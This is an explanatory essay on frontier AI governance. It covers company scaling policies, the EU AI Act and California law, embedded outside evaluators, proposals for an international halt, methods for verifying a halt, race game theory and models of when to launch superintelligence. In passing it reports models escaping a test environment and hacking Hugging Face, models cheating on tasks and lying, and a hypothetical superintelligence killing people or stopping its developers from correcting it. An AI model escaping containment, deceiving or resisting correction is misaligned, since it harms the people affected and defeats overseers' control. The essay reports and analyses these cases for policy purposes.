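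Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of ASL-4. When it released Claude Opus 4, it had described the ASL-4 thresholds but not those tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any safeguard it already had.

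An April revision made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, and the current text has it "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
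- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In the remaining case, at least one rival is close and cannot show that its model is safe. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in this case, although it considered the case likely enough to rewrite its policy. Neither promise applies to a model that crosses a biological weapons threshold but can't automate AI research.

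Anthropic can still pause without having promised to. In November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security, and its chief executive, Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also suspended the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In both cases Anthropic chose the conditions and will decide when they are met.

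### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission can fine a company that breaches them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no capability thresholds. A voluntary code of practice lists four kinds of risk that developers should examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. However, developers still define how much risk is acceptable.

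Another part of the Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Protections against biased hiring software will therefore come later, while the duties for frontier models remain in force.

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier AI developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It mostly requires openness, whereas a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier would have imposed safety and testing obligations. Under SB 53, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with over 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report critical safety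 incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and it may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic also addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so the state probably could not enforce everything in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

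California has used older laws too. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over models that escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Such laws can apply to AI without listing its specific dangers, though prosecutors tend to use them after something has gone wrong. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

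The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of it. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories as accepting that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

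For now nobody can enforce the Accord in court. None of the four layers sets a threshold or obliges a company to stop. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path to self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

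### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these measures depend on what companies report about themselves. Outside reviewers, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, can catch weak arguments in these reports. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from models that automate research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR saw some non-public material, but a reviewer who receives a finished report still depends a good deal on what the company chose to investigate.

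Embedded evaluators can inspect a company's systems directly. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are unusually generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a lower tier in which evaluators do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, the nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

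OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of work:

| Evaluator | Subject at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
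| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

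Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the organizations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

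Both companies also choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, whatever its contract allows it to publish.

### Arguments for managing named risks

Targeted rules don't affect most uses of a model. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons has little effect on a hospital that uses the model to summarize records, whereas a halt to development would prevent the hospital from getting the next model.

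They also let lawmakers learn as the risks become clearer. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that nobody in 2023 knew exactly what form AI's risks would take, so detailed laws might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws first. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to require outside tests of frontier models and give government the power to block a release. The weakness of this approach is that a government must recognize each danger soon enough to legislate, and Amodei himself describes legislatures as very slow.

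In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that competition spreads good practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, job candidates choose the company with better safeguards, and its rivals then copy those safeguards. Some evidence supports this, since other companies wrote frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic announced its own. But OpenAI's agreements show that a company can copy a practice in name while giving outsiders less access.

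*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for resilience instead of policies designed for one forecast. Resilience means improving society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, including harm that nobody predicted. Experts disagree deeply about which AI risks are real, they note, and a policy designed for one forecast can do damage if another proves correct. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might keep it from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to flaws in the same few systems.

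Narayanan and Kapoor's point about where to put defenses applies even to dangers that everyone has listed. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. An email provider can check the sender and the links, whichever model wrote the message. In biology, the equivalent defense would be pandemic preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers and hire technical experts.

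Resilience works best when each harm is small enough for people to learn from. It offers much less protection against a first attack that kills millions, or against an AI system that nobody can shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and think people can keep control of it. Anyone who expects sudden jumps in capabilities has much less reason to rely on adaptation.

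OpenAI has used a similar argument for releasing AI broadly. Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to road improvements and seat-belt laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But many people died on the roads before those measures arrived, and OpenAI profits from wide release.

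### Objections

Company frameworks set thresholds only for the dangers they list, and the lists differ. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Amodei considers cyberattacks the most immediate danger, and cybersecurity comes first among the four areas in which he wants compulsory tests. Anthropic describes the policy as only one part of its approach and deals with other concerns elsewhere.

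Companies also set the thresholds themselves, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much discretion this gives them. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, probably because of automation. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

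In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress steady, however sharply progress would have slowed without it. A reasonable argument for this is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But Anthropic wrote the definition and would itself face the stricter duties. Five months earlier, it had acknowledged that ruling out that an older version of the threshold had been crossed required more subjective judgment than it liked. Neither SB 53 nor the Accord gives anyone else the power to set the threshold.

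Competition makes a promise harder to keep once a model nears the threshold where the promise applies. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise, because people had relied on the old policy to make important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic's defense is that promising to stop even if its competitors continued might have made the world less safe. If that is right, a voluntary pause can't be relied on in a close race, even if the company is sincere.

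Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only if it has strong evidence that its rivals can show their models are safe, and a rival's own assurances are poor evidence. Outside evaluators embedded at every frontier company and free to publish their findings could provide better evidence. But OpenAI's current agreements are too narrow for that, and no American law requires companies to host such evaluators.

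## Plans for a halt and whether rival states would keep to one

A company that pauses alone in a close race may let a less careful rival get ahead, so supporters of a halt want governments to stop every developer at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known argument for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if developers built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI.

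*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers, gives a short argument for a halt. An automated process builds a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can edit those numbers to give the model a particular goal. Models are also getting better at long tasks, which means they are getting better at pursuing goals. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of doing something else. Its developers could not correct the mistake afterward, because the system would be able to stop them.

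As evidence, MIRI's researchers note that companies have not solved much easier problems. Users still get around safeguards, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but they fall well short of showing that extinction is certain. The case for a halt does not need certainty, though, since many experts put the risk at around 10 per cent, and governments regulate nuclear power strictly because of dangers hundreds of times less likely.

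The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 requires even less agreement. It puts the burden of proof on developers, so someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still sign it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached the consensus it calls for, or how governments would stop a developer that continued anyway.

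### Three designs

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries then join. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the training computation at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so people could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable.

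The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without government action, it would have arrived in 2030. The two countries first declare their computing power and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that make companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Companies keep the model weights secret, because anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. Plan A therefore mostly paces development, but the project also describes a much longer halt, Plan S, which it considers a serious alternative.

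The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would apply only in the United States at first. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department toward an international ban.

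| | Draft agreement | Plan A | Sanders–Casar Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research toward superintelligence | All new training at first, then any research that the governments agree to ban | Superintelligence, plus advanced AI until federal rules exist |
| How long | Possibly decades | A delay of about ten years | Permanently for superintelligence, with no fixed length for the pause |
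| Enforcement | Inspections and sanctions, then disruption of illegal projects | Mutual inspection, open research and the threat of losing data centers | Up to 20 years in prison and the "corporate death penalty" |
| What ends it | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | Confidence that AI systems are aligned | For the pause, a working regulator with safety rules |
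| What stays legal | Existing models, small training runs and narrow tools such as self-driving software | Existing models during the pause, then new ones under monitoring | Less advanced AI, then approved advanced systems |

The Act covers more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to the usual definition of AGI. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 may already have been able to help with such weapons, so a strict regulator might find that models on sale today break the law.

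A limit on the number of operations used in training is easier to apply than a limit on capabilities, because an inspector can estimate that number before a run starts, when nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

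### Checking that the other side has stopped

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories. This makes chips much easier to track than software or ideas, and both international plans start with them.

Under the draft agreement, governments would first look for existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Rodriguez and Cox write in their account of Plan A that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries can declare. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

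The remaining 1.5 per cent could still matter. Suppose the world had 10 million chips like Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, and the search missed 150,000 of them. If each did 400 trillion useful operations per second, together they could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than five hours. However, a single site holding all of them would use around 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Spreading the chips across many small sites would make them harder to find but would make training much slower.

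Tracking new chips is easier. The factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them, so the two governments could order manufacturers to sell only to licensed buyers and could send auditors to check. American export controls already do some of this.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or run a finished one. They would at first need constant physical access to the chips, although the coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant monitors inside them. Outside monitored sites, the draft would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the rate above, would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Checking need not be very expensive. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware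 for Plan A would cost a few billion dollars and that each new data center would cost up to 1 per cent more.

Better algorithms are a harder problem. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips that anyone may own could perform those operations in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress.

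MIRI would respond by restricting the research itself. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training uses approved methods. This is the most intrusive part of the draft and probably the least reliable, because a new algorithm can start as an idea in one person's notebook.

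Plan A also slows algorithmic progress, but by bringing research into the open. In reply to the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who can still talk freely will probably discover a much more efficient algorithm. He would restrict publication and keep Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about the algorithm and could run it in secret. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but that it was open to such restrictions if they had enough political support.

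A secret project would also matter more under a long halt than under Plan A. Under Plan A, the open projects keep advancing, so a secret one using smuggled chips would have trouble catching up. Under a long halt, the open projects stop, so even a slow secret project could eventually get ahead.

All of this assumes that dangerous models don't exist yet. Once a company has trained one, inspectors must also control how people run it, as MIRI's researchers acknowledge. They must do the same for a model that can do much of the work of AI research, the ability that Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to detect. The draft's technical case therefore gets weaker the longer governments wait.

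### When stopping is the best choice

Critics of a halt often accept that both countries would be better off if both stopped, but object that each would do even better by continuing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) expresses this view in numbers, of which only the order matters, and then revises them.

| What the two countries do | Your payoff according to supporters of racing | Your payoff after the revision |
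|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both halted. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

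Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think winning the race is worth less than its supporters assume, because a rival can steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centers before the winner gains lasting dominance. They also think racing is more dangerous than supporters admit, because haste makes accidents and misuse more likely and a country that expects to lose might start a war. Under these revised estimates, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

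A government loses nothing by racing, and racing leaves it better off if its rival turns out to be racing too, so a nervous government would still race. The argument for restraint therefore depends on one country's choice affecting the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing persuades a rival to race too, while restraint leaves time for agreements or threats. In 2025 they did not think a real race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier models and many such models were free to download.

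A more detailed model puts a price on catastrophe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give each country a choice between racing and pausing. If a country that races gets to superintelligence first, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. If a country that pauses gets there first, there is none, but pausing makes it less likely to be first. A country's expected payoff is:

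P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Here s₁ is the chance that the country's own system is safe, which is 1 if the country pauses and 0.85 if it races, and s₂ is the same chance for its rival's system. W is the winner's advantage, and if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is C times as bad as a safe win is good.

For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology, a country that races beats one that pauses about 82 per cent of the time. The formula then gives these payoffs:

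| What the two countries do | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only you race | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Only your rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

For example, racing alone when C = 4 gives 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20.

With these settings, racing is better whatever the rival does if C is below about 1.6, and pausing is better whatever the rival does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each country prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust, and inspections could change it. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably set C far above 8.9.

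These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If uncertainty about the technology doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing no longer gives such a clear advantage. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues expect adding countries would make a pause harder to sustain. They treat each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, whereas an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest.

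The model's definition of a pause matters even more, because a country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them ends up with safe superintelligence. That fits slow, careful development much better than a ban under which nobody builds it. Modeling a permanent ban would require a separate payoff for a world without superintelligence, and a government that expects enormous benefits from superintelligence might rate that world much lower than 0.50. The model therefore supports pacing or a temporary halt more than it supports the Sanders–Casar ban.

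In the model, a country with a large enough lead can pause and still probably win, while the country behind is tempted to race past it. The model subtracts a fixed amount of speed for pausing, but in a real halt the leader would lose more ground every month that its rival kept going. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

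### What Washington and Beijing have done

President Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from America's lead. At the United Nations in September 2026, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and predicted that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead at a year or more and did not want to share the technology (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In the model's terms, he sees a large advantage for the winner and little harm from a catastrophe, and under those conditions racing is usually the best choice.

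The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

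On November 10, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC afterward that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Chinese state media reported a more general call from Xi for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Even if the promise is sincere, neither side could easily check it. Harack (2025), in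 *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

The two governments have announced nothing that limits training or lets either inspect the other's data centers. MIRI's plan would begin with measures to build confidence and share information, so the dialogue could be a first step toward a halt, or it could equally make a race less accident-prone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). MIRI's draft also uses export controls, but mainly against countries that refuse to join. When the United States uses them against China, Beijing may reasonably suspect that any agreement is meant to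 keep China behind.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that governments now see loss of control as more damaging than they once did, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, a declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that followed. But a halt depends on how the people in power see the risk, and in the United States that changed after one election, when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

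The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control both houses of Congress, although several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Asked about China, Sanders compared his approach to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports a treaty more than it supports a pause that would bind American companies before China has agreed to anything.

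### Breaking a halt

Even if an agreement makes secret projects detectable, it may not be able to stop a country from pursuing one openly. MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, then lets countries disrupt the project by other means. Some strategists would rely on the threat of disruption even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt it makes to build superintelligence, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, with missiles.

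Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms would eventually make large data centers unnecessary, leaving much less to attack. If data centers became resistant to hacking, states could only threaten them with military attack, and a single mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data center could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an unrestrained race also makes war more likely, and they cannot tell which danger is greater.

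A country could also leave the agreement and race ahead with the chips it already has. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would prevent this, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI's researchers decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI.

### State power and lost benefits

Governments that can track chips, approve training runs and question researchers could abuse those powers. MIRI's researchers concede this in their draft agreement but consider the alternative worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, the agreement would also define the new powers narrowly and make their use public. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence would be close without a halt. If it is far off, people would have to accept surveillance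 now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

In Plan A's scenario, China would not gain power by default as AI advances, because the United States is ahead. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI could still concentrate power within China in the hands of the Communist Party. He also criticizes the plan for assuming that an American president could quickly take charge of private laboratories and bind the country to a ten-year agreement, when Congress and the courts would both have a say.

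A halt would also delay some of AI's benefits, and Aguirre concedes that his plan for Tool AI would too. Casar emphasizes that his bill would still allow AI that leads to medical breakthroughs, and the draft agreement protects narrow tools, so a small program that predicts how proteins fold would probably be legal. But patients might wait decades for a cure that required a much better general-purpose model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued against very long delays for this reason. MIRI's researchers reply that leaders could end a halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough.

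### Ending a halt

The AI Futures Project objects to a decades-long halt mainly because it thinks the halt would probably collapse. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted about thirty years. The project expects that even a well-run version of its Plan S could fail within a decade or so, and the race might then resume at a worse moment. It would rather let AI advance slowly while governments cooperate, and use the improved models to help with alignment research.

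MIRI's researchers doubt that AI can do that work safely. Early systems may not be good enough to solve alignment, and more capable ones may be dangerous before anyone has solved it. The researchers also admit that the treaty they propose might fail. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

The choice between the two plans therefore depends mainly on how long a treaty would last and how much safety work would benefit from more capable AI. The AI Futures Project accepts that a long halt is better if the treaty is stable and more capable AI would add little to safety. A supporter of longer delays, commenting on the project's announcement, suggested a compromise that would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

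Plan A would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous in one respect, because countries would keep building data centers while it was in force. To address this, the plan would put the new data centers where a rival could seize them. China would build its own in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other captured them. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host potential military targets, and the chips would have to be destroyed before anyone could use them to train a dangerous model.

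Even a stable agreement needs a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in great detail how to make computing power visible but has no real procedure for making decisions. If American inspectors found a Chinese experiment alarming and Chinese scientists considered it safe, the two governments would have to negotiate. The draft agreement would give such decisions to an executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China.

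## Models of how long to wait before launching superintelligence

How long a halt should last depends partly on what people lose while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs them against the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

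Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now, and leaves the impersonal view for future work. He uses his models to find the launch date that gives those people the most life.

### The go/no-go rule

In the simplest version there are two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. The rule uses these quantities:

- x, the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone
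- m₀, the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence
- m₁, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch
- q₀ and q₁, how good a year of life is without superintelligence and after a successful launch

If the yearly chance of dying stays at m, people live another 1/m years on average. Never launching therefore gives each person q₀/m₀ years, adjusted for quality. Launching gives q₁/m₁ with probability 1 − x, and otherwise nothing. Launching is better if

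(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If life is no better than before, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. With a 97 per cent risk, the remaining 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise expect.

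The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if those 60 years are also twice as good.

In Roussel and colleagues' race model, evenly matched countries do better by racing if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Here a catastrophe takes 40 years of life from the average person and success adds 1,360, so the ratio is about 0.03. A government that counted only its citizens' expected years of life would therefore race.

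The rule also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a failed launch could be worse than death if, for example, the people controlling the system kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

### When waiting stops paying

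Governments could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Suppose this research removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year. After t years, the risk is P = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r = −ln(1 − g). If g is 10 per cent, r is about 0.105.

Postponing the launch a little longer has three effects, given here in years of life per person for each year of delay:

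- The risk falls at the rate rP, and avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1/m₁ years, so people gain rP/m₁.
- People live their ordinary lives in the meantime, so they gain 1.
- People die at the rate m₀, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − P at 1/m₁ years, so the loss is m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

rP/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

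P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Appendix A of Bostrom's paper gives the best launch date as t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], which is the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to P*. If safety research makes no progress, r is zero and P* is 97 per cent, the same limit as in the go/no-go rule.

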